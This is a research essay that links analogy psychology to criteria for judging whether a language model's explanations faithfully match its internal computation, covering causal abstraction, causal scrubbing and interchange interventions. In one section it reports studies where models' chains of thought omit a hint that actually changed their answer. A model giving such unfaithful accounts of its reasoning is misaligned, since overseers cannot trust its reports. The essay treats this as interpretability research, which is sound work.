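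In Gentner and Toupin's experiment, some children heard a version of a story that made the plot's causal structure explicit. It described the hero as jealous and ended with a moral that tied his jealousy to what happened. Other children heard a version that described him as good-looking and had no moral. The events in between were the same in both versions, and the researchers scored only those events.

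Both age groups did best when lookalike characters kept the same roles and worst in the cross-mapped condition, where the lookalikes swapped roles. The causal structure significantly helped only the older children, and only in the cross-mapped condition. Memory seems a poor explanation, because every child had already acted out the original story correctly, and children did almost perfectly with the easy characters whichever version they had heard.

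Gentner and Toupin think that people can use the causal structure to catch mistakes in matching objects. Suppose someone learning the atom analogy mixes up two objects and concludes that the electron is heavier than the nucleus. If they also know that the sun's greater mass makes the planet revolve around it, they can notice that in their atom the heavier body revolves around the lighter one. Someone who knows only the separate facts can't catch the mistake this way. Some of the older children corrected themselves like this, with remarks such as "No, wait, it's the greedy one who got stuck in the well".

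The age difference is less certain. Younger children may be unable to map whole systems of relations, or they may just know too little about how jealousy or greed leads to trouble. Gentner and Toupin couldn't separate these possibilities, and thought a more sensitive method might show the benefit at a younger age.

### Constraints as pressures

The results so far fit structure-mapping theory, but they also fit a rival theory that Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard proposed in 1989. In their account, people consider structure, similarity and purpose together, and settle on the best compromise when these conflict. Structure favours matches that are one-to-one and consistent. Similarity favours pairing predicates with similar meanings. Purpose favours correspondences that the reasoner already assumes or considers important.

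Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, describe the program that implements this, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine or ACME. It builds a network in which each unit stands for one possible correspondence, such as Kuwait = Poland. Units that support each other have excitatory links. Rivals, such as Kuwait = Poland and Kuwait = Austria, have inhibitory ones. Two special units add excitation for similarity and purpose. The program then updates every unit's activation $a_j$ repeatedly until the network settles:

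$$a_j(t+1) = a_j(t)(1-d) + e_j\,[1 - a_j(t)] + i_j\,[a_j(t) + 0.3],$$

where $d$ is a small decay of 0.005, $e_j$ is the total excitation reaching the unit, and $i_j$ is the total inhibition, which is negative. Activations stay between −0.3 and 1.

A unit at 0.5 that receives an excitation of 0.02, a made-up figure, rises to about 0.51 if it has no active rival. With one rival at 0.5 and the inhibitory weight of 0.16 that Spellman and Holyoak used, $i_j$ is −0.08 and the unit falls to about 0.44. A rival therefore lowers a unit's activation, but both can stay active if both have enough support. This could never happen within a single interpretation in the structure-mapping engine.

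### Matching two wars

Spellman and Holyoak tested the theory on an analogy that people were using at the time. In the two days after the Gulf War began in January 1991, they asked students to suppose that Saddam Hussein corresponded to Hitler, and to say who or what in the Second World War corresponded to Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and George Bush. Of the 122 students who tried, many knew too little history to answer fully. The main analysis covers 42:

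| | United States = United States | United States = Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush = Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush = Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Thirty-four of the 42 students kept the leader with his country in their matches. Their match for the United States also affected their match for Saudi Arabia. Of the 16 students who matched the United States to its earlier self and found a match for Saudi Arabia, 8 chose Britain for Saudi Arabia. None of the 7 who had already matched the United States to Britain did so.

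But some students gave one country several partners. Twelve of the 122 matched Kuwait to two or three countries, most often Poland and Austria, and nine did the same for the United States. The partners generally played similar parts, so these answers weren't random. Several students said that Kuwait corresponded to the countries Germany had taken over, treating those countries as a single partner. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they group features into a supernode.

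In a second experiment, 76 students read slanted but accurate histories. Some histories were meant to make students split leaders from their countries, for example by stressing Churchill's leadership and America's supplies, but they didn't have this effect. Among the 50 students who gave a single clear answer for both Bush and the United States, 86% of those who read such a history still kept the pair together, compared with 89% of those who read a history that favoured doing so.

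A third experiment used fictional countries to put more pressure on students to match a ruler and his country separately. Students had to match a rich country with a good president to one of two others, one rich and one poor. In the crossed version, an evil dictator ruled the rich one and a kind king ruled the poor one. Of the 22 students who gave clear answers, 9 matched the president to the king but the president's country to the dictator's. When the king ruled the rich country, none of 24 split the president from his country in this way.

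Spellman and Holyoak predicted this from the soft theory, but strict rules also allow it. Parallel connectivity applies only to statements that are part of the match, so a student who omits the statements about who rules whom can match the good leaders and the rich countries on other grounds without breaking the rule.

ACME failed to reproduce one result of the same experiment. In the crossed version, the program matched the president's country to both candidates almost equally, at 0.59 and 0.57, while nearly all the students picked one. Of the 59 students whose data Spellman and Holyoak kept, 56 gave only one-to-one matches, even though the instructions invited them to list "match or matches". Spellman and Holyoak suggest that different students attended to different parts of the stories, whereas the program gave every part equal weight.

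### Two matches or one merged match?

Someone who lists two matches for Kuwait in an analogy may have in mind one loose mapping or two strict ones, and the difference affects what they can infer. *The One-to-One Constraint in Analogical Mapping and Inference* (Krawczyk, Holyoak and Hummel, 2005) gives the example of using Iraq's defeat in Kuwait to reason about Russia invading Afghanistan and Argentina invading the Falklands. Someone who merged the two matches could conclude that Russia was driven out of the Falklands.

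Markman (1997), in *Constraints on analogical inference*, had looked for such mixed inferences and found almost none. The stories were about university departments, and in the mixed inferences one department won a grant and another hired the assistants. When Krawczyk and colleagues asked 30 students to rate how likely the inferences were without any analogy, the consistent ones averaged 6.72 out of 10 and the mixed ones 3.22. People might therefore have avoided the mixed inferences simply because they seemed unlikely.

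Krawczyk and colleagues invented alien species for their own experiment and rotated the details so that plausibility could not favour either kind of inference. One species, the Zaliffs, shared one trait with the Elicks and another with the Doxors. When Elicks feed, one neighbouring species grooms and another shows off its jumping, but when Doxors feed, the neighbours do other things. The 32 students first listed which species corresponded, then predicted how the Zaliffs' neighbours would behave. The instructions urged them to make as many predictions as possible.

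The students listed an average of 1.90 partners for species like the Zaliffs, and 21 of the 32 gave both correct partners every time. But they made only 1% of the possible mixed inferences, compared with 66% of the consistent ones. Krawczyk and colleagues conclude that people form several separate one-to-one matches and report them all when asked. The structure-mapping engine handles ambiguity the same way.

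However, the design made mixing somewhat unlikely. The stories stated that each neighbour performs its action only while the other performs its own, so a student who had merged the two matches could still have avoided mixed inferences by remembering that statement.

On balance, the data support the strict view for inference and the soft view for what people list when asked. They also support the soft view of the role of purpose, though less clearly. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, report a 1996 study by Spellman and Holyoak in which people who could map two situations in either of two ways chose the mapping whose inferences served their goals. Structure-mapping theory can explain this if goals affect how people describe the situations before mapping them, or which result they keep afterwards. Clement and Gentner's students had no problem to solve in either story, so a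 goal of that kind can't be necessary for preferring connected facts.

### Explanations built from several sources

In all of these experiments, people match one situation to one other. Hummel, Licato and Bringsjord (2014) argue in *Analogy, explanation, and proof* that explaining something is different, because people often combine several pieces of knowledge to do it. Their example comes from an earlier study that asked people to explain why ministers of religion prefer Coke to Pepsi. A typical answer was that ministers tend to be conservative and perhaps the Coke corporation supports conservative causes. This answer draws on knowledge about ministers, about companies and about why people like products. People therefore have to match the minister to something in more than one of these pieces of knowledge.

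Hummel and colleagues adapted LISA, a neural network model of analogy that represents which object fills which role by making their units fire at the same time. They added units that group statements into causes and effects, so that retrieving an effect from memory tends to bring its cause along. The program retrieves something relevant, matches it to the fact it has to explain, and infers what is missing. It then treats each inferred fact as something new to explain:

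| Cycle | Fact to explain | Knowledge retrieved | Correspondences | Facts inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ministers prefer Coke | People prefer products of companies they agree with | Ministers = person; Coke = product | Ministers agree with a corporation; the corporation produces Coke |
| 2 | Ministers agree with the corporation | Parties who believe the same thing agree | Ministers = first party; corporation = second party | Both believe the same thing |

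Each cycle is one-to-one, but "ministers" has a different partner in each, so the finished explanation is not one-to-one. The program never has to check whether those partners refer to the same thing, because it needs only the correspondences in the current cycle.

To measure how well this works, Hummel and colleagues ran the program 60 times on the statement that ministers dislike Coke. Its memory included the fact that Coke used to contain cocaine. It found nothing relevant in 16 runs, and in another 10 it made inferences without linking them causally to the statement. The other 34 runs produced causal explanations, of which 8 had one link, 8 had two and 18 had three. Most of the three-link explanations included the unnecessary claim that the corporation is immoral too.

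The program cannot judge any of this for itself. In earlier runs, on why ministers prefer Coke, it occasionally retrieved the wrong knowledge and concluded that ministers and the drink support the same cause. It matched this conclusion as readily as the sensible one. Hummel and colleagues also wrote the knowledge the program used, so the simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not that people use it.

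Still, the model is a good argument against allowing each item only one partner across everything an explanation draws on. That rule would reject the reasonable account of the ministers. The model is a weaker argument against one-to-one matching within each source, because it keeps that restriction, much as Krawczyk and colleagues' students seem to have kept their two matches apart. It also doesn't settle what to require when comparing one finished explanation with one computation.

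### Convincing matches and true ones

Clement and Gentner chose fictional subjects so that the truth could not influence the students' choices. They also told the students in the first experiment to imagine defending the analogy in a debate. The results show which facts people find persuasive in support of an analogy. A persuasive match can still produce a false inference, as it did with caloric.

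In the Gulf War answers, Bush as Roosevelt leading America and Bush as Churchill leading Britain are both coherent, but they are incompatible with each other. We can't tell from their structure which is right, or whether Saddam Hussein was like Hitler in the first place. Spellman and Holyoak had told the students to answer whether or not they thought the analogy appropriate. Its appropriateness mattered more outside the laboratory, since they think it would be little exaggeration to say that "the United States went to war over an analogy".

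People can also invent matching structure that isn't there. When students in Clement and Gentner's experiment chose the fact without a shared cause, they often justified the choice by making up a shared cause. Some insisted that the robots had adapted to one planet, though in the version they had read, the robots had not. Someone comparing a language model's explanation with a graph of its computation could easily do the same and read into the graph a cause that the explanation led them to expect.

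## Criteria for a faithful correspondence

Setting the rules for a match before looking at a graph helps us avoid reading an expected cause into it. The rules of structure-mapping theory describe how people match two situations, so we need to justify each rule separately before using it to test whether an explanation is true of a model.

The arguments are easier to check on a small network, a simplified version of one in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by researchers at an AI safety organisation. The network takes three numbers, x, y and z. Component A tests whether x exceeds 3, and component B tests whether y exceeds 3. Component C reads z, but nothing uses its result. Component D outputs "yes" if A or B is true, and "no" otherwise. Suppose the network could describe how it works and gave one of these explanations:

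| Explanation | Fit with the network | Inputs on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes if x exceeds 3 or y exceeds 3, otherwise no" | Accurate; leaves out only C, which has no effect | None |
| "Yes if there is a number above 3 among x and y, otherwise no" | Merges A, B and D into one step | None |
| "If x exceeds 3, the answer is yes" | Omits B | None, but it gives no answer when x is 3 or less |
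| "Yes if x, y or z exceeds 3, otherwise no" | Invents a role for C | Those where only z exceeds 3 |
| "Yes if x and y both exceed 3, otherwise no" | Contradicts D | Those where exactly one of x and y exceeds 3 |

### How many components may match one step?

The merged explanation has a single step, which A, B and D carry out together. Strict one-to-one matching would pair that step with only one of them, and none would be a correct match, because A doesn't receive y, B doesn't receive x, and D receives neither number. The problem would be much worse in a language model, where a step that takes five words to state may involve a great many features, so almost any explanation short enough to read would fail.

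But without any limit, a match no longer gives definite predictions. If the step "x exceeds 3" could match both A and C, we couldn't predict the effect of switching it off, because switching off A can change the output and switching off C never does.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, keep the limit but apply it to groups. They treat the network and the explanation as two causal models, a detailed one $L$ and a simple one $H$. An alignment sorts the variables of $L$ into groups that do not overlap, with one group for each variable of $H$ and a leftover group for everything the explanation ignores. It also needs a rule for translating the values in each group into a value of the matching variable. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention $i$ that the alignment can translate,

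$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all variables after a run, $\tau$ translates values from the network to the explanation, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. In other words, we can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the explanation, and we should end up in the same place.

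Researchers usually test a correspondence with an interchange intervention. They use activation patching to replace the values of a group of model components with those from another input, called the source, make the matching change in the explanation, and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree.

On the small network, the input (1, 2, 7) gives "no". If we replace A's value with the one it has on the source input (8, 0, 4), the output becomes "yes". The accurate explanation predicts this because it requires only one of the two tests to succeed. The explanation that requires both numbers to exceed 3 predicts "no".

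Geiger and colleagues also give a hand-built network in which groups of neurons are essential. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and it answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The explanation has three steps: compare the first pair, compare the second pair, and check whether the two results agree. Four neurons together carry the first comparison, another four carry the second, and all eight neurons in a later layer go into the leftover group. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 input combinations for a swap from one source and 531,441 for a swap from two. The network and the explanation agree on all of them.

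Interchange interventions can also expose an explanation that is right on every ordinary input. Another of Geiger and colleagues' networks outputs the larger of two positive numbers:

$$Y_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \max(0,\,x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = x_1 + x_2, \quad Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3).$$

For inputs 5 and 2, the intermediate values are 3, 0 and 7, and half their sum is 5. Geiger and colleagues simplify the network with three operations, which they prove are enough to build any alignment. They remove $Y_3$ by making $Z$ depend directly on the inputs, merge $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into one variable, and merge that variable's values until it records only which input is larger. The resulting explanation is that the network finds which number is larger, then outputs that number.

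They present this as an abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. Suppose we run the network on 2 and 5 while setting $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ to their values for 5 and 2. According to the explanation, the network should now treat its first number as the larger one and output 2. It outputs ½(3 + 0 + 7) = 5 instead. The last operation removed the size of the difference, which the network uses.

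Trained networks rarely divide into separate groups of neurons, because one neuron can help represent several concepts. Geiger and colleagues therefore translate the activations into new coordinates first and look for separate groups there. For a network trained on the shape task rather than built by hand, they could learn a rotation after which the three-step explanation was an abstraction of the network. Translation makes it realistic to require non-overlapping groups, but some formal results show that a match proves less when researchers have more freedom in choosing the translation.

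A match can also fail because the alignment is wrong. Stanford AI Lab warns in *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* that researchers who test the wrong alignment may miss a causal structure that exists.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's method has a stricter matching rule, which requires the mapping from the explanation graph to the model's graph to be an injective graph homomorphism. This means that distinct nodes in the explanation must correspond to distinct nodes in the model, and every arrow in the explanation must also exist between the corresponding nodes in the model. The model may have other nodes and arrows, but the explanation then implies that they don't matter.

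Taken literally, the matching rule forbids matching a group of components to one step. In practice, the researchers often regroup or split the model's computations before matching, a stage the rule doesn't cover. They reduced one small transformer to five computations this way.

To test an explanation, the method swaps activations in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is right, all at once. For the accurate explanation of the small network, a run could go like this:

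1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "yes".
2. Any other input with the answer "yes" should do just as well for D, so draw one, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. On that input, A is true and B is false. Compute A from a new input on which it is true, such as (6, 9, 1), and B from a new input on which it is false, such as (9, 2, 5).
4. Compute C from an input drawn at random.
5. Compute D from these values and compare its output with the original answer.

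D still outputs "yes", as it should. The researchers repeat these swaps many times and check whether the model performs as well on average as it did without them. An explanation in which only x matters would also allow random values for B. If each number were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the network would still keep its original answer in about 81% of runs, so an explanation can score high despite a serious omission.

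Redwood Research lists several ways in which a false explanation can pass. If two features always occur together in the test data, the method cannot distinguish which one a component detects. For example, if A tests whether x exceeds 3, but x and z always exceed 3 together, the explanation "A tests whether z exceeds 3" would also pass. Some models also have circuits that suppress a heuristic where it doesn't apply. On data where the heuristic always applies, those circuits only worsen the model's performance, so an explanation that ignores them can seem complete. Computing two correlated activations from separate inputs can also reduce noise, which makes the scrubbed model look better than it should.

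Using averages is also a problem because, if coin flips decided the correct labels, no swap would change the network's expected accuracy, and any explanation would pass.

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence on its own, but explanations of real models have trouble passing it. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later commented that it makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive. Shlegeris also doubted that interpretability research would produce very faithful explanations of anything but toy models. If Shlegeris is right, we would learn little from a criterion that only a perfect match can meet, since every explanation of a real model would fail it.

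### Causes in the right roles

Parallel connectivity is the easiest rule to defend. If "x exceeds 3" corresponds to A and the answer corresponds to D, then the stated dependence between them must correspond to an influence of A on D. Matching "x exceeds 3" with B would fail because it requires an arrow from x to B, which doesn't exist.

The rule needs one qualification because explanations skip steps. "The answer is yes because x is 5" links the input directly to the answer, while the network reaches the answer through the intermediate variable A. Causal abstraction allows this omission, since removing a variable connects its causes to its effects. Causal scrubbing would require someone to redraw the model's graph first. It seems reasonable to let an arrow in the explanation correspond to a path in the network, as long as the influence runs along that path.

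A faithful explanation must also combine its inputs the same way the model does. "Yes if x or y exceeds 3" and "yes if both exceed 3" have the same graph, with two tests feeding one answer, so comparing nodes and arrows can't show which explanation is true. Structure-mapping theory avoids this problem by letting a relation match only the same relation, so OR would not match AND.

In the analogy between water and heat, that rule made the match depend on wording. A network's components aren't labeled with words, but researchers can set A and B to every combination of values and observe D. They can therefore check whether a component computes the stated function without relying on the wording. In this respect, a network is easier to test than the situations in the psychological experiments.

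Philosophers of neuroscience have debated a similar requirement for scientific models. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model only redescribes a phenomenon unless its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes the requirement in full. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependences between them must correspond to causal relations between components. In structure-mapping terms, the requirement covers objects, relations and roles.

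It is difficult to say how much of an explanation has to correspond to the computation. Ross notes that Kaplan reads the requirement very weakly, so that a model needs only one variable that corresponds to a real component. On that reading, the explanation that invents a role for C would pass, because its claims about x and y have real counterparts. Kaplan also holds that an explanation improves as it includes more relevant mechanistic detail.

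Ross disputes this using a model of how neurons fire. The model has only two variables, one for the factors that raise a neuron's voltage and one for those that bring it back down. It fits neurons with different ion channels, and Ross argues that it explains why these neurons behave alike even though it leaves out the molecular details that differ between them.

The example is persuasive, but Ross wants to explain what many different systems have in common, whereas a language model's faithful self-explanation has to be true of the one computation that produced the answer. Ross's argument is still a good reason not to reward detail for its own sake. For example, describing C does not improve an explanation of the small network.

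### Predictions the explanation does not mention

When an explanation is compared with a model, the natural equivalent of a candidate inference is a prediction about an intervention. The accurate explanation of the small network doesn't mention what happens if someone forces A to be false on the input (5, 6, 7), but it implies that the answer will still be "yes". It also implies that forcing B to be false as well will change the answer to "no", and that changing z will have no effect. All three predictions can be checked, and they are hard to fake by fitting a story to known facts.

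The predictions have to cover the model's internal computation as well as its behaviour. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour near a given input. Geiger and colleagues criticise it for ignoring the complex model's internal structure.

Even interchange interventions can miss an error if researchers compare only the final outputs. Suppose the small network's explanation said that it finds the larger of x and y and tests whether that number exceeds 3. This explanation predicts the correct output on every input. If we match "the larger number" with A and B as a group, it also predicts the output correctly after every swap of that group. But A and B hold only one yes-or-no value each, so they can't store the larger number. For example, they are in the same state for the inputs (5, 0, 1) and (8, 0, 1). The explanation therefore fails the full definition of causal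 abstraction, which covers intermediate values, even though its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

The main objection to this criterion is that it can test an explanation on unfair predictions. Swapping activations can put a model in a state that no real input would produce, and an explanation of ordinary behaviour may not have been meant to cover that state. In their graded version of faithfulness, Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose which interventions to sample, how to measure the similarity of the results, and how to combine the scores. They think the right choices depend on the use, so a safety-critical domain might call for a perfect match on some inputs. This is sensible, but it means that 90% accuracy under one set of choices is weak evidence of accuracy under another.

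### Connected claims

The argument for systematicity is that it lets a reader work out more from an explanation. Suppose a model reaches its answer by two separate routes with three links each, and two explanations each get four of the six links right, so both score 67% on a simple count. The first explanation has both errors on the same route, so a reader can follow the other route from the input to the answer and predict the effect of a change anywhere along it. The second has an error on each route, so it gives no complete account of how the input led to the answer.

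Connected errors also seem worse than isolated ones. The stray hypotenuse of 16 in the triangle solution did little damage because no later line used it. But if an explanation invents a premise and bases four further steps on it, all of those steps mislead the reader about what the model did. The preference for connected successes can conflict with the preference for isolated errors. In the two-route example, the same explanation has both the connected successes and the connected errors.

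Redwood Research's results show the value of testing connected claims together. The researchers studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets balances. They claimed that three attention heads passed the important information to the output, and made further claims about what those heads depended on. When they tested the claims about two of the heads, the scrubbed model recovered 88% of the original performance. Testing the claim about the third head instead gave 84%, and testing all the claims together gave 72%. The joint loss of 28 points equals the sum of the separate losses, 12 and 16, even though that sum counts twice any loss from the shared claim about which heads matter. The whole explanation was therefore at least as inaccurate as the separate tests indicated.

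The best objection to systematicity is that the model may not be systematic. It may reach an answer through several unrelated shortcuts that all support it, and an accurate report of them would be a plain list. A bonus for connected claims would favour a neat false story over that list. The experiments on people suggest that readers find connected stories convincing, which makes this more worrying. If we use systematicity at all, it should apply only to links that interventions have already confirmed. Even then, nobody has a principled way to set the size of the bonus.

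### Omissions and other partial matches

An explanation that partly matches a model's computation can still be true if it merges steps, which loses detail, or omits them, which leaves the reader with fewer predictions. It is false if it invents steps or contradicts the computation. For example, "if x exceeds 3, the answer is yes" is true even though it omits B, but the word "only" makes "the answer depends only on x" false, because B also affects the answer.

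Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers often mistake omission for unfaithfulness. They criticise a common test in which researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer and its chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the chain counts as unfaithful. They ran this test on three small models with three sets of questions. Besides the professor's opinion, they tried hints hidden in metadata and black squares that marked an answer. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful under this test.

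Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed. The first replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% with one model and the black squares. The second trains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether this changes the answer it gives without a chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. These chains clearly had some connection to the answers, but neither test shows that they gave the reason for the switch.

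Their next argument is that if a model leaves out the hint only because an explanation has to be selective, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. They drew 128 samples for each question. If $n$ of these switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, then

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over questions. This is the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the other two kinds of hint, extra samples made almost no difference for any of the three. Qwen-3-32B, a larger model that Zaman and Srivastava ran in its reasoning mode, improved with all three kinds.

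However, the score rises with $k$ whenever a model mentions the hint at all. If 5 out of 100 explanations mention it, faithful@16 is 0.59, but a user who reads one explanation has only a 5% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge the worry about cherry-picking, but reply that if mentions were random, the score would follow similar trends for every kind of hint and differ only in its base rate. However, a difference in base rates is enough to produce what they found. A model that mentions a hint in one run out of eight would score about 0.88 at $k = 16$, while one that mentions it in one run out of a thousand would score below 0.02, so its curve would look flat.

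Their mediation analysis is better evidence. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and chain $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the hinted question and the chain the model writes for it. The direct effect of the hint is $p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$, which keeps the original chain. The effect through the chain is $p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$, which keeps the original question. With the professor's hint, the effect through the chain was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The hint therefore affected the answer partly through the chains. But a chain that invented facts in favour of the hinted answer would have the same kind of effect, so this result doesn't show that the chains accurately explain why the model switched.

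It is also hard to measure whether a chain mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used another model to judge this, and its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. They repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on chains that did not contain the words of the hint, and their findings held.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out is different from saying something false, but the omitted cause may be the one that matters. Ross notes that on the theory of causation Kaplan and Craver rely on, explaining something means citing the causes that "make a difference" to it. Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test puts one factor ahead of the others, but in these cases the hint is a cause that makes a difference by design, since the model gave another answer without it.

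On the small network, the importance of an omission depends on the input. For (5, 1, 7), an explanation loses nothing by leaving out C and little by leaving out B, but if it leaves out A, it omits the only reason for the "yes". It makes sense to weigh an omission by the effect of what is missing. For (5, 6, 7), an either-or case, researchers would have to switch off A and B together to measure that effect.

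### The criteria

These arguments suggest the following criteria for a faithful explanation:

1. Each stated step corresponds to one component or one group of components. (Contested: causal scrubbing allows groups only if someone redraws the model's graph first.)
2. The groups for different steps do not overlap. (Contested: it is unclear how freely researchers may translate activations to achieve this.)
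3. Each stated dependence corresponds to a causal influence between the matching parts, in the same direction.
4. Each matched part computes the function that the explanation gives it.
5. Everything that the explanation presents as a cause has a counterpart that can affect the answer.
6. The explanation correctly predicts the results of interventions it does not mention. (Contested: researchers disagree about which interventions to use and whether intermediate values must match too.)
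7. The explanation does not omit a cause that made a large difference to the answer. (Contested: Zaman and Srivastava would call this incompleteness.)
8. Confirmed links count for more when they form a complete route to the answer, and invented premises count for more when other steps depend on them. (Contested: this may favour neat stories over accurate lists.)

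## Proofs that an unrestricted match is too easy to find

The criteria don't specify how freely researchers may translate a model's activations before looking for parts that match an explanation. If they may use any translation, almost any network that solves a task matches almost any step-by-step account of how to solve it, so even a perfect match is very weak evidence that the account is true. Philosophers of computation ran into the same problem decades ago when they asked whether rocks and walls could count as running programs.

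### Can a rock run a program?

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. *Computation, implementation, cognition* (Shagrir, 2012) notes that this would threaten to make some computational theories of the mind trivial, since a rock would run the same programs as a brain. The paper also cites John Searle's similar claim that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

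These arguments rely on a simple view of implementation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) spells out. A system implements a machine if we can pair the system's physical states with the machine's states so that, whenever the machine would move from one state to another, the system moves between the paired states. On this view, a rock warming in the sun implements a traffic light that cycles through red, green and amber. The rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states, and we can label the first one red, the second green, the third amber and the fourth red again. The rock's states only need to be distinct, because we choose the labels that produce the right sequence.

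The traffic light could also have a button that turns green straight to red. The labels cover only the states the rock happened to pass through, so they don't determine what it would have done if someone had pressed the button. Chalmers (1996) made a similar reply to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* He argued that a system must also be disposed to make the transitions the machine would have made in other circumstances, and must have a separate part for each component of the machine's state.

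The dispute continued. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended the weaker result that every open system, over a finite period, implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. Shagrir argued that theories strict enough to avoid Putnam's conclusion still allow one system to implement several different machines at once. According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, defenders of computational theories have generally responded by adding constraints to the mapping.

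Interchange interventions, which swap in activations from another input, test what a model would have done in other circumstances. They therefore meet Chalmers's main demand, but meeting it is not enough.

### Which translations count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply the old debate to neural networks. They propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some translation. A translation redescribes the system's variables without losing information, so one can recover the original values. Rotating a network's activations is a simple example.

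They also give a more troubling example, in which a circuit takes two pairs of shapes and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. One component compares the first pair, and another works out the final answer directly from all four shapes. No component holds the result of comparing the second pair, but we can calculate it, because the second pair matches exactly when the first comparison and the final answer have the same value. If we use the calculated value as a variable, the circuit fits the usual three-step explanation.

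To change the first comparison without changing the second, a researcher has to fix one component and also rewire the other so that it depends only on the last two shapes. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the intuition that this circuit doesn't really use the three-step method. But if we only want to control one well-defined behaviour, they are inclined to accept any translation that lets us do so. They ask for more when we want to predict what the system will do in new situations.

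### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how little an unrestricted translation demands. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has an unlimited supply of activation patterns that would produce it.
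4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these conditions, some translation always makes the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention. The conditions are fairly weak for a language model. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second one.

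We can illustrate the trick with a very small network that decides whether a whole number x exceeds 3. Its hidden layer has two neurons. The first computes x − 3, the second is always 0, and the network answers "yes" if the first is positive. Suppose we also have two contradictory explanations of the network. Both state that it compares x with 3, but in one the comparison decides the answer, while in the other it has no effect and the network gets the answer some other way.

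Consider only the inputs 1 and 5, which produce the hidden states (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Our translation gives each hidden state a pair of codes, the first for the comparison and the second for everything else. Input 1 gets the codes (1, 1) and input 5 gets (5, 5). An interchange intervention on the comparison swaps the first code and creates the pairs (5, 1) and (1, 5). Neither input produces these pairs, so we are free to choose which hidden states they translate back to:

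| Codes | Origin | Hidden state and answer if the comparison decides | Hidden state and answer if it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Input 1 | (−2, 0): no | (−2, 0): no |
| (5, 5) | Input 5 | (2, 0): yes | (2, 0): yes |
| (5, 1) | Input 1, comparison from 5 | (1, 1): yes | (−1, 1): no |
| (1, 5) | Input 5, comparison from 1 | (−1, 1): no | (1, 1): yes |

Each explanation passes every swap under its own translation. The proof builds a similar translation for all inputs, layer by layer. Each code identifies the input completely, so it contains every value the algorithm uses, and some unused hidden state always produces the algorithm's answer. This is the same argument as the one about the rock, except that we now choose labels for the states that interventions create.

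### What happens with trained and untrained networks

A translation that exists may still be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations on one set of swaps and tested them on another. They compared linear maps, which are essentially rotations, with flexible non-linear ones.

One of their tests had a known right answer. The formula "(a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f)" can be worked out as written or in the shorter form "c = d and (a = b or e = f)". They trained a small network to use the longer method in its second layer. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy in that layer was almost perfect for the longer method and about 75% for the shorter one. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished. When they trained a network to use the shorter method instead, the longer method scored about 65% with linear maps, and both methods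 scored perfectly with non-linear maps.

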